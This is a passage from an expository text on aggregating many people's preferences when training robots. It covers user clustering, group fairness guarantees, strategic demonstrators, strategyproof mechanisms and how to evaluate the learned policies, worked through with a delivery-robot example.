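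The owner can tell that separate service is an improvement without knowing the hidden scale. Group Y gains compared with A for everyone, group X gains compared with B for everyone, and neither group loses in either comparison. Separate service therefore has the highest total utility whatever the exchange rate $k$ between the groups, and neither group has a reason to object to it.

### When one person's service affects the others

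The argument works only if each person's utility depends solely on what the robot does for them. An exoskeleton meets this condition because assisting one wearer doesn't change how another walks. So does a home assistant, if each home has its own and everyone in the home agrees on what it should do.

In a shared corridor, the route a robot takes for one person usually affects other people too. Suppose group Y dislikes route A because the robot rattles past their desks, whoever the parcel is for. If all five people get equally many parcels, using each person's preferred route for their own parcels sends the robot along A on 60% of deliveries and along B on 40%. If people care only about this overall traffic, each member of group X gets 0.88 and each member of group Y gets 0.12. The total is 2.88, which is less than A alone would give. Even with a separate rule for each group, everyone is affected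 by the same mix of routes, so the owner still has to decide who gets less than they want.

Most buildings are probably somewhere in between. If a share $\lambda$ of each person's utility comes from their own deliveries and the rest from the overall traffic, separate service gives a total utility of $2.88+0.72\lambda$, which exceeds 3.0 when $\lambda$ is above one sixth. But for any $\lambda$ below 1, group X does worse than with A for everyone, so comparing the two options still requires an exchange rate between people's utilities.

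### Waiting and parking in shared space

A waiting robot can stand in only one place at a time, so everyone nearby shares the result. In *Robots waiting for the elevator*, Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025) looked for socially acceptable places for a robot to wait for a lift it shares with people. They learned these places from experts' labels, which are expensive because they require knowledge of the social norms, the robot and its service. The experts therefore settle any conflict between the lift's users in advance.

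Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, asked the users themselves. Eighty-four people who had lived with Astro, Amazon's home robot, for at least two weeks marked good and bad parking areas on a map of their own home. The researchers trained one model on all the maps. It looks at the surroundings of a spot and gives the probabilities that the spot is bad, neutral or good. They used three categories so that the model could represent a spot that some users like and others reject. To pick a spot, however, the robot needs a single score, and they computed it as

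$$U=0\cdot P(\text{bad})+\tfrac12\cdot P(\text{neutral})+1\cdot P(\text{good}).$$

A spot that half the users call good and half call bad scores 0.5, and so does a spot that everyone considers neutral. The model can represent this disagreement, but the score hides it by averaging. An owner who wanted to avoid upsetting anyone could use the same probabilities to rule out spots with a high chance of being bad.

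Some users told the researchers that the robot should always park near a wall, out of the way, while others wanted it in the open, where they could see it. Bryant and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether such differences come from personal taste or from features of the homes that the maps leave out. Because different homes can have different models, they suggest adapting the robot to each household. That wouldn't settle disagreements within a household, which are absent from the data because only one person marked each map.

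In an earlier experiment, *Teaching a Robot Where to Park*, Bryant, Etiene and colleagues had four annotators rate each of 562 parking spots on a five-point scale. All four agreed on only 102 spots, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The average standard deviation was slightly lower when the annotators saw three-dimensional images (0.60) than when they saw plain maps (0.68), so some of the disagreement may have come from doors and kitchens that the maps didn't show.

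### What each extra policy costs

Even where the robot can serve people separately, one policy per person may be a bad idea. One reason Kim and colleagues give is that each user provides only a few labels, and some of those are mistakes. Pooling answers from people who want the same thing makes these mistakes matter less. At $\beta=5$, the majority of three answers from one member of group X has a 9% chance of getting A and B the wrong way round. With three answers from each of the group's three members, the chance falls to about 1.3%. Training each policy on one person's answers alone loses this benefit.

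The second reason is that somebody has to validate every policy before people use it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration treats powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as Class II devices, and its requirements include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer that learned a separate policy for each of a thousand wearers would find it very hard to meet these requirements for every policy.

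For the delivery robot, a second policy raises the total by 0.6, and a third adds nothing because the members of each group have identical utilities. If group Y's utilities were $k$ times those in the table, the second policy would add $0.6k$ for $k$ up to 1.5, and 0.9 for any larger $k$. So the owner can know that two policies are better than one without knowing whether the improvement is enough to justify validating the second.

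### How PREC sorts users into clusters

Kim and colleagues propose a compromise called PREC, for Preference-based Reward Clustering. The manufacturer picks a number of clusters $K$, and the method sorts users into them and trains one policy for each. It has five steps:

1. *Learn to describe movement.* A network called an encoder turns each state and action into 128 numbers. It trains by predicting how the state will change next, using everyone's trajectories but none of their labels, so mistaken labels can't distort it. It then stays fixed.
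2. *Set up $K$ reward functions.* Each is a small network that takes the encoder's output and returns a reward. A short stretch of movement $\tau$ gets a score $\hat R_k(\tau)$, the average reward over its steps. The model assumes that a user in cluster $k$ labels the stretch good with probability $\sigma(\hat R_k(\tau))$.
3. *Assign users to clusters.* For each user and each cluster, the method multiplies together the probabilities of all the user's labels under that cluster's reward, and then multiplies by a fixed weight for the cluster. The user joins the cluster with the highest result.
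4. *Update the reward functions.* Each cluster's reward trains on the labels of its members, and also slightly on everyone else's. After this, the method returns to step 3, for eight rounds in all.
5. *Train the policies.* Each cluster's reward scores the same collection of recorded movements, and reinforcement learning finds a policy for that cluster from the recordings alone.

Step 3 works like the sorting in multi-intention IRL, except that it sorts people instead of single demonstrations, and someone chooses the number of clusters. Suppose a user has labelled three stretches. The first cluster's reward gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second's gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.504 for the first cluster and 0.12 for the second. If the clusters have equal weights, the user belongs to the first with a probability of 81%, so the method assigns them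 to that cluster.

Step 4 is what the researchers call a *leaky* update. User $i$'s labels count towards cluster $k$ with weight

$$\omega_{ik}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if user } i \text{ is in cluster } k,\\ \nu & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and $\nu$ is 0.05 in the experiments. Without the leak, a cluster that briefly has only one or two members would fit their few labels too closely, and this would spoil the next round of assignments. Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed cluster weights, the alternation between steps 3 and 4 never lowers the quantity it tries to maximise. That doesn't guarantee that it finds the best clusters.

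The leak affects small clusters most. With 30 users who each give the same number of labels, about 5% of the training weight for a cluster of 15 comes from users outside it, compared with 41% for a cluster of two. So even when a small minority has its own cluster, other users' labels still substantially influence its reward function.

### Thirty simulated users

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, leaving real people and physical robots to future work. Each user had their own weights on three qualities, such as stability, energy efficiency and regularity of gait, and labelled a stretch of movement good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Users gave 50 labels each on two of the tasks and 100 on the other two. In some runs the researchers added noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

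Every user had the same cut-off for "good". Some real people are stricter than others, so a strict user and a lenient one with identical tastes could end up in different clusters.

The first test measured how well PREC groups similar users. It used the silhouette score, which is higher when users resemble their own cluster more than the neighbouring one. With two clusters, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27. Two of the alternatives had access to the three qualities that users cared about, but they estimated each user's preferences separately before clustering, and with 50 labels per user those estimates were poor.

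In the second test, each user's utility was the score that their own weights gave to the movements of the policy serving them. The researchers used three welfare measures: the average utility, the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which falls when utilities are unequal. They compared PREC with a single policy trained on everyone's labels, a separate policy for each user, and three other methods for learning from many users.

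According to Kim and colleagues, PREC with three or five clusters did best on all three measures in all four tasks when the labels contained no noise, and the pattern largely held with noise. They present this comparison as a chart, without exact figures, and its caption claims only near-best performance in most cases once the two-cluster version is included. They do give figures for PREC itself, averaged over versions with two, three and five clusters:

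| Task | Average | Worst-off 30% | Geometric mean | Worst-off 30%, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.565 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 | 0.146 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.553 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 | 0.364 |

The leak helped the worst-off users in every task, so in these tests the benefit of steadier training outweighed the harm of diluting small clusters. But this benefit depended on the shared encoder. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary network, adding the leak lowered the average on Hopper from 0.680 to 0.643.

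The best choice depends heavily on the number of labels per user. On Hopper, with 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better overall than either a single policy or individual ones. With 500 labels, individual policies had the highest average and geometric mean. When labels were scarce, the single policy gave the worst-off users the best or nearly the best result, but that result fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. A manufacturer concerned mainly with the worst-off users therefore can't assume that clusters will help them when there is little data.

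### A guarantee for overlapping groups

PREC has to discover its clusters, but sometimes a manufacturer already knows relevant facts about its users, such as their age or whether they have children. These facts define overlapping groups, and the robot can give each person only one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of facts becomes impractical, because even five yes-or-no facts produce 32 combinations, many with very few people.

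*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) solves this for language models, but its mathematics needs only a list of options and comparisons between them. The method keeps a lottery over the options and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups. The user makes a single comparison between two options, at least one of which can come from that mixture, and the method uses the answer to update the lottery and weight of each of those groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds.

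Each group's distortion compares the policy with the best single lottery for that group. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$, then with enough data each group's distortion is no higher than the best limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite option, the guarantee is much better, and distortion approaches 1 if the policy is free to choose that option every time. Groups X and Y each have a shared favourite, so an owner who knew each person's group could expect close to the best result for both.

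Distortion for the whole population can fall below 1, because the benchmark is limited to one lottery for everyone. In the building example, separate service gives an average utility of 0.72 and the best single route gives 0.60, so the distortion for all five people is 0.60/0.72, or about 0.83.

The worst-case guarantee requires many users. With three routes and three groups, the smallest with 40% of the population, the formula gives about 290,000 users for 95% confidence that no group prefers some other lottery by more than 55% to 45%. The requirement grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half the size.

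In practice, far fewer people may be enough. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treated the ratings as utilities, and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. The six groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. For each method, the researchers measured distortion in whichever group did worst:

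| Method | Distortion in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Lottery depends on the person's groups | 1.08 |
| Every coffee equally likely, with no learning | 1.12 |
| Same method, but with everybody as the only group | 1.25 |
| One maximal lottery for everybody | 1.28 |

Both methods that learned one lottery for everybody did worse by this measure than choosing a coffee at random. They gave more probability to the coffees that most people liked, which left groups with different tastes worse off. The learned group policy did better than random choice, but only by 0.04. One reason may be that the researchers kept every lottery fairly close to random, so no method could serve anyone their favourite coffee more than about 73% of the time.

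The experiment was also favourable to group policies in other ways. Brodkey and colleagues had already explored the data and chose three of the groups because their preferences went against the general pattern. They also assume that a one-point difference in rating means the same for everyone, so the experiment still relies on interpersonal comparison. One person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else's, but in a corridor where everybody hears the robot, a group's welfare depends on the policies that other groups receive. The guarantee doesn't cover that case.

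### What clusters protect, and what somebody still has to decide

The main argument for clusters is that they protect minorities from being outvoted. If group Y has its own policy, it gets route B whether group X has three members or 300. Under plurality or a simple total, group Y would soon lose all influence as group X grew.

Clustering still aggregates preferences within each cluster. If the members of a PREC cluster all label the same stretch of movement, and a share $q$ of them call it good, the best fit without the leak is $\sigma(\hat R_k)=q$. A flexible enough reward function therefore ranks movements by the share of members who approve of them. This is approval voting, just as pooled comparisons give a Borda count. A movement that 60% of the cluster approve of ranks above one that 55% approve of, however much the other 40% dislike it. Clustering reduces this problem only to the extent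 that the members of each cluster agree.

Limiting the number of policies also brings back the conflict between groups. Suppose a sixth person joins the building, with utilities of 0, 0.2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the owner can afford only two policies. Each person gets whichever of the two routes they prefer:

| Routes on offer | Each person in group X | Each person in group Y | Sixth person | Total | Lowest |
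|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

Offering A and C gives the highest total but leaves out group Y's favourite. To protect the worst-off person, the pair has to be B and C, which leaves out group X's favourite. With three policies, everyone would get their favourite. Whoever sets $K$ therefore decides whether there is a conflict, and if there is, the choice of welfare function determines which group loses its favourite. PREC looks for the clusters that best predict people's labels, without using a welfare function, and the researchers calculate welfare only afterwards.

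Kim and colleagues present $K$ as a setting that the manufacturer can adjust according to, for example, how strict regulations are. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but the people who would lose their policy if $K$ fell from three to two have no say in it. The manufacturer could at least report how the worst-off users fare at each value of $K$, although for real users this would require knowing their utility functions, which are unknown.

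A system can learn a separate reward function for each person and still train only one policy. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) represents each person's reward function as a weighted combination of a few shared ones. She cites work on language models in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. When people need a single decision, each person's reward model ranks the options and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. She has tested this only with simulated annotators. For a robot in a shared corridor, the same approach would let the owner learn what each person wants from a few answers, train one policy, and openly choose the rule for combining their preferences.

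## Demonstrators who exaggerate to steer the robot

The methods described so far assume that people show the robot what they really want. This is reasonable with a single user, because the person and the robot share a goal and the person gains by teaching well. Such a user may still exaggerate, for instance by swinging wide around a plant to show that it matters, but this helps the robot learn what the user wants. Fickinger and colleagues cite work showing that doing the task as well as possible is generally not the best way to teach a robot.

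With several users, the robot tries to maximise a combination of everyone's utilities, while each person cares about their own. Someone who knows how the robot combines demonstrations may then do better by misleading it.

### The mean and the median

Suppose the robot learns how much room to leave when it passes people in the corridor. Two people demonstrate a clearance of 0.5 m, and a third wants 1.0 m. If the third person demonstrates 1.0 m and the robot takes the mean, it leaves 0.67 m. The third person can raise the mean to 1.0 m by demonstrating 2.0 m instead. In general, someone who wants the mean of $N$ demonstrations to be $x^*$ should demonstrate $Nx^*$ minus the sum of the other demonstrations.

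The other two can retaliate. If the corridor allows at most 2.0 m, their best reply is to demonstrate 0 m each, which brings the mean back to 0.67 m and leaves nobody able to improve their own result. If the corridor allowed 2.4 m, the same contest would end at 0.8 m, even though everyone's wishes are the same, because the width of the corridor determines the clearance once everybody exaggerates.

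The median of the three demonstrations stays at 0.5 m whatever the third person does. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) credit Hervé Moulin with showing in 1980 that medians are strategyproof under certain conditions. The standard condition is that preferences are single-peaked on one dimension, with the peak here at each person's ideal clearance. Someone whose ideal is above the median can't raise the median by demonstrating an even larger clearance. They can only lower it, by demonstrating a clearance below it, which makes them worse off.

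The argument fails if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose someone would like the robot to squeeze past at 0.3 m and would accept 1.5 m, but hates 0.8 m because they can't tell whether to step aside. If the other two people demonstrate 0.8 m and 1.5 m, an honest demonstration of 0.3 m makes the median 0.8 m. Demonstrating 1.5 m instead makes the median 1.5 m, which this person prefers.

The median also ignores how much the outcome matters to each person. If the third person needs 1.0 m to get past in a wheelchair and the others barely care, the robot still leaves 0.5 m.

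With several features, taking the median of each weight separately can make the robot ignore improvements that everyone would like. Suppose one person cares only about speed, another only about quiet, and a third only about distance from people. Each gives that feature a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The median weight on every feature is then 0, so the robot has no reason to be fast, quiet or distant, although improving all three would please everybody. The mean would give each feature a weight of 1/3.

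### Gibbard's theorem

Using votes instead of averages doesn't remove the problem. If two members of group X claim to prefer route C to route B, B's Borda score falls from 7 to 5, and their favourite, A, wins with 6. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that almost every method has the same problem, including methods that randomise.

Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to robots as follows. Each of $N$ people chooses a demonstration from a finite set, and a mechanism turns these demonstrations into a lottery over the robot's trajectories. The mechanism is *straightforward* if every person, whatever their utilities, has a demonstration that is at least as good for them as any other, regardless of what the others do. Setting aside a technical condition on the demonstrations, any straightforward mechanism must be a probability mixture of two kinds:

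- *duple* mechanisms, in which the robot can only ever follow one of two trajectories
- *unilateral* mechanisms, in which one person chooses from a fixed menu of lotteries and nobody else has any influence.

A dictatorship is unilateral, but so is a rule under which one person names two routes and the robot tosses a coin between them.

Fickinger and colleagues conclude that none of the straightforward mechanisms is acceptable. This seems too strong, because a mixture can treat people equally. For each delivery, the robot could draw one of the five people at random and copy their demonstration. Nobody would gain by lying. This gives the same 60–40 mix of A and B as when each person assigns an equal share of the probability. Both methods have the drawback that the robot never takes a compromise route that is nobody's favourite.

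The theorem assumes that people may have any utilities over the outcomes. Utilities that are sums of rewards for each step are slightly more restricted, because two trajectories with the same steps in a different order must have the same total. This restriction doesn't help the owner much, because three routes through separate corridors can still have any utilities.

### Computing the best lie

If good lies were hard to find, people might not bother. Fickinger and colleagues show that they are easy to compute when the robot fits one maximum-entropy reward to everyone's demonstrations. Since the fitted policy matches the average features of the demonstrations, a strategic person wants this average to equal $\mu_i$, the expected features of the policy that is best for them. They should therefore demonstrate a trajectory with features

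$$\phi(\tau_i)=N\mu_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j).$$

This is the clearance calculation again, with a list of features in place of a single number. No trajectory may have exactly these features, so the person looks for the closest achievable ones. In terms of occupancy measures, the problem is

$$\min_{d}\;\Big\|\sum_{t,s,a} d_t(s,a)\,\phi(s)-\Big(N\mu_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j)\Big)\Big\|^2,$$

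where $d$ is a point in the occupancy polytope. A computer can solve this least-squares problem in polynomial time.

The solution brings the average as close as possible to the person's ideal. If the average can't reach that ideal, the closest average may not be the one they like most, so the solution is not always the best lie. The person also has to know or guess what the others will demonstrate.

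Fickinger and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated grid with two people. According to their earlier paper, the test used a grid of 5 by 6 squares, three features and 40 steps. The second person weighted the features 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, which the second person also liked, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, the solver found a dishonest demonstration that served the second person better. The computation took very little time.

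### Demonstrations with real consequences

Lying costs nothing if a demonstration is only a lesson. But if people demonstrate while doing real work, a false demonstration has a price. Someone who prefers route A but steers their own parcel along B has to live with that delivery. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Person $i$ then chooses a demonstration to maximise

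$$c\,R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb E\big[R_i(\tau_R)\big],$$

where $\tau_R$ is the robot's later trajectory, which depends on everyone's demonstrations, and $c$ is the weight the person gives to the consequences of their own.

If the reward for each step is a whole number between 0 and $M$, Fickinger and colleagues state that every mechanism is straightforward when $c>M$. This bound is too low for trajectories with more than one step, because rewards add up. Suppose there are two steps, with $M=1$ and $c=1.5$. An honest demonstration has a reward of 2 but leads to a robot trajectory worth 0, while a lie has a reward of 1 and leads to a trajectory worth 2. The demonstrator's total is $1.5\times2+0=3.0$ for the honest demonstration and $1.5\times1+2=3.5$ for the lie. Over $T$ steps, a lie can increase the reward from the robot's trajectory by up to $TM$ while reducing the demonstration's reward by as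 little as 1, so the condition should be $c>TM$.

For rewards that aren't whole numbers, they give the bound $M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest reward for a single step and any lower one. This bound also needs correcting for trajectory length, and the relevant gap is between the total rewards of a person's best and next best demonstrations.

With the three routes, someone in group X loses at least 0.3 by demonstrating the wrong route and can gain at most 1.0 from the robot, so $c$ must exceed 3.3. For group Y, the figures are 0.1 and 0.3, so $c$ must exceed 3. These ratios don't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities, so the owner doesn't have to compare one person's utilities with another's.

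But this requirement is hard to meet. If all deliveries matter equally, $c$ is the number of deliveries a person demonstrates divided by the number the robot later makes for them. Ten demonstrations before a thousand robot deliveries give $c=0.01$. In the grid test, the second person had reason to be honest only when $c$ was above about 100, though welfare then rose significantly.

Smaller weights still help keep people honest. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Suppose someone in group X, who values A at 1, B at 0.7 and C at 0, shares the robot with one person who votes for B and another who votes for C. Voting for A produces a three-way tie, worth $(1+0.7+0)/3=0.57$ on average. Voting for B guarantees 0.7, so this person does better by lying. If the vote is also a real delivery, weighted by $c=1$, honesty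 gives $1+0.57=1.57$, which is more than the $0.7+0.7=1.4$ from lying.

To find out how common such cases are, scale each person's three utilities to add up to 1, so that every possible person is a point in a triangle. With $u_1$ for the favourite and $u_2$ for the second choice, lying can pay when

$$(1+c)\,u_2>c\,u_1+\tfrac13 .$$

This region covers $\frac{1}{3(1+2c)}$ of the triangle. The share is one third at $c=0$ and one ninth at $c=1$, which agrees with the result Fickinger and colleagues report. Their earlier paper puts the reduction at one ninth, but the calculation gives two ninths. At $c=0.01$, the share is still 32.7%, so ten demonstrations before a thousand deliveries offer almost no protection.

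### Learning more than each person's favourite

Even an honest demonstration usually reveals only a person's favourite option. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of two people whose utilities for three options are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Their honest demonstrations show the first and third options, but the second has the highest total utility, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others.

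Fickinger and colleagues examined this difficulty in their earlier paper, using a simpler game called the *multi-principal bandit apprentice*. The game consists of a list of actions, with no states. At each turn, the robot either acts itself or lets one of the people choose an action. The people already know their own rewards, and the robot sees which action they choose but not the reward they get. If there is only one person and they always choose their best action, the robot can watch briefly and then copy them without loss. With several people, the robot's total loss in some cases grows in proportion to the number of turns, because the robot can't work out which action is best for the group just from knowing each person's favourite.

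The bandit game also shows that giving people more turns can discourage lying. Suppose everyone gets $T$ turns, and the robot treats each person's most frequent choice as their vote and then acts once. To change their vote, a liar has to choose the wrong action in about half their turns. Someone in group X would lose at least $0.3\times T/2$ and gain at most 1.0, so seven turns are enough to make lying a net loss.

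To learn more than favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that carries out each person's choice of action only the first time they make it:

1. In each round, everyone chooses an action. If a person hasn't chosen that action before, the robot carries it out and adds $1/t$ to the action's score, where $t$ is the number of the round.
2. After each round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks an action at random. Over all the rounds, this happens half the time.
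3. If the robot gets through every round, it picks an action with probability proportional to its score.

People prefer good outcomes sooner, so they have a reason to choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. If there are $M$ actions and everyone's utilities add up to the same total, the distortion grows no faster than $\sqrt{M\log M}$.

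The worst-case guarantee makes the robot's choices much worse in ordinary cases. If the five people in the building reveal their true rankings, the scores are 3.67 for A, 3.5 for B and 2.0 for C. With the random stops included, the robot settles on C about 28% of the time, although everybody prefers B to C.

### Misreporting comparisons

Comparisons are easier to fake than demonstrations, because a person only has to click on the wrong video. Kleine Buening and colleagues study people who answer comparisons as if they had different reward weights. Suppose one person cares only about speed and another only about quiet, each with a weight of 1. Run P scores 0.5 on both features, and run Q scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quiet. If both people answer honestly, the totals are 1.0 for P and 0.75 for Q. If the first person pretends to dislike quiet, with a weight of −1, P's total falls to 0.5 while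 Q's stays at 0.75, so the robot chooses Q.

Choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person doesn't prevent this. If the second person's weights are 0.5 and 0.5, honest answers give a minimum utility of 0.5 for P and 0.375 for Q. With the same lie, the first person appears to get nothing from P, so Q has the higher minimum and is again chosen.

A single demonstrator who lies can make the robot choose a much worse run. In a version of another of the paper's examples, four people care only about speed, with a weight of 0.25 each, and the fifth cares only about passing a window, with a weight of 1. One run scores 0.999 on speed and 0 on everything else. Another scores 0.01 on the window, 0 on speed and 1 on the colour of the robot's light, which nobody cares about. If the fifth person pretends to care only about the light, the second run's apparent total is 1, so the robot chooses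 it and the true total falls from 0.999 to 0.01.

Preventing all such lies can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of people. For methods that don't randomise, the proof uses Gibbard's result that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if three or more outcomes are possible. Suppose one of five people is the dictator and values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The robot chooses A, which gives a total of 1, although B would give 4.99.

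The paper's proof for randomised methods needs a repair because it replaces Gibbard's unilateral mechanisms with dictatorships. In its example, everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, which they like almost as much. With five people, a dictatorship gets about 20% of the best total. Tossing a coin between one fixed person's top two options is also strategyproof, but it gets about 60%. Giving each person two favourites that nobody else shares, instead of one, brings the coin toss down to about 20% as well.

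To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's reward weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Find all the medians, feature by feature, that these ranges allow.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

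The restriction is that the robot can set each feature independently of the others. If it can be fast or slow and loud or quiet, all four combinations must be possible. With perfect estimates, the robot then raises a feature if its median weight is positive and lowers it if the median is negative. In effect, people hold a majority vote on each feature, and nobody gains by voting against their own wishes.

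Robots often don't satisfy this restriction, because going faster usually makes more noise. Suppose only P and Q are available, and three people have weights on speed and quiet of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). With the median weights, 0.5 and 0.4, P beats Q by 0.45 to 0.375. The first person prefers Q, by 0.75 to 0.7. If they claim not to care about quiet, the median weight on quiet falls to 0 and Q wins.

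Even under the restriction, people have some incentive to lie when data are limited. The most they can gain is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this bound. The comparisons have to cover everything the robot might do, not just the best policy, because a lie could push the robot towards any policy.

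Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the loss of average utility. One term in the bound shrinks as more people participate, but the other grows unless each person also answers more questions. To keep the second term from growing when the number of people doubles, each person must give four times as many answers.

The proof that adding more people helps assumes that the median of people's weights approaches the mean, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of people put a weight of 1 on speed and 40% put −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6. The robot then goes fast however many people take part, even though going slowly would give higher average utility.

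### Making people pay for their influence

Payments can discourage lies without ignoring how strongly people feel. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask people for probabilities instead of single choices. In their example of a lie, one person's true probabilities for two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else reports 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales these two numbers to sum to 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first person instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is 0.6 and 0.4, which matches their true probabilities.

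Their remedy follows the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The robot chooses the outcome with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and each person pays for the extra distance that their report imposes on the others:

$$\text{payment}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,x)-\min_{y}\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,y).$$

Here $P_j$ is person $j$'s report, $x$ is the chosen outcome and $d$ measures distance. The last term doesn't depend on person $i$'s report. The rest of their loss is the others' distance from the outcome plus their own true distance. If they report honestly, the rule minimises that sum, so lying can't reduce their loss.

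The same formula works for clearances. If $d$ is the squared difference in metres, the best outcome is the mean of the demonstrated clearances. A third person who honestly demonstrates 1.0 m gets 0.67 m, so their squared difference is 0.11 and their payment is 0.06. Demonstrating 2.0 m instead gets them the 1.0 m they want, but raises their payment to 0.5.

This calculation subtracts money from utility at a fixed rate. A payment that deters one person may not deter a richer colleague, so the owner is again comparing people, this time by what they will pay. Fickinger and colleagues raise this objection when discussing voting systems that charge people. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the payments as taxes, or that a company could include them in annotators' pay. Either seems more plausible for paid annotators than for care home residents.

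### Whether people exaggerate in practice

None of these papers measures how often real people exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues simulate their strategic demonstrators, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer theory without experiments. Park and colleagues' experiments with reward models for text summaries don't test the payments.

The closest real case in this work is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the messages were and partly to how many there were. They argue that it wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences.

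Tay's users could lie anonymously and without consequences, and many of them wanted to be entertained. To get more clearance from the delivery robot by exaggerating, a colleague would have to know that it averages demonstrations, guess what the others will show it, and then steer it two metres wide of everyone in full view of the people in the corridor.

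## Checking the result when the true utilities stay hidden

Suppose the owner has made all these decisions and the robot now takes route B. Calculating everyone's average utility won't settle whether B was the better choice, because the answer depends on the scaling. A has the higher average on the hidden scale, but B does if the owner first rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Every score of this kind requires a comparison between people, which the data couldn't provide. An owner who picks a route using one scaling and then checks it with the same scaling will always find that it scores well.

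Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't help, because populations with different average utilities can give identical answers, as the examples of pooling showed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the resulting error in the average reward can be arbitrarily large, even with only two types of people and two options.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers can test a method on simulated people whose rewards they have set, as in the warehouse experiment and the test of PREC. They can then compute the true welfare, at least on the scale they chose. Such a test shows whether the method works when its assumptions about people hold, and how badly it does when the researchers violate one. It can't show whether real people fit the assumptions.

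Another option is to set aside some of people's real answers or ratings, as the coffee experiment did, and see how well the learned policy or reward does on them. Predicting comparisons doesn't require a common scale, so good predictions don't show that the scale is right. Disagreement among people also limits the score, even when the model has no faults. In a large population with the building's mix of people and $\beta=5$, a perfect model of the pooled answers predicts choices between A and B correctly 56% of the time, while a model given each person's group is correct 82% of the time.

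The owner can also show people the finished robot and ask whether they prefer it to an alternative. This check doesn't use the inferred rewards, so errors in them can't hide a bad result. But people can judge only the alternatives they see, and counting their answers is itself a way of combining their preferences by vote.

### Synthetic labels and crowd labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried the same learning methods on simulated and real answers. They compared *active querying*, in which the robot asks the question it expects to learn most from, with asking questions at random. They tested five methods for tracking the robot's uncertainty about a neural-network reward on twelve simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. In the main experiments, each method started with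 8 answers and received 60 more, to questions chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The score was the log-likelihood of the answers to 3,000 other questions, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the answers actually given.

The synthetic answers came from the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=7$, so about 5–15% of them were mistakes. Active querying significantly beat random querying for three of the five methods. It did not significantly beat random querying for dropout, a common method, or for Zhou and Biyik's own method, where the difference was small ($p=0.077$). With two other common rules for picking questions, active querying didn't beat random querying for either of the two strongest methods.

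Zhou and Biyik then used answers that real people gave on a crowdsourcing platform. None of the five methods fitted these answers well, and none did better with active querying than with random querying. They think this is probably because the crowd's answers mix several different preferences. Their own method keeps a single bell-shaped estimate of the reward's parameters, and they designed it mainly for one annotator.

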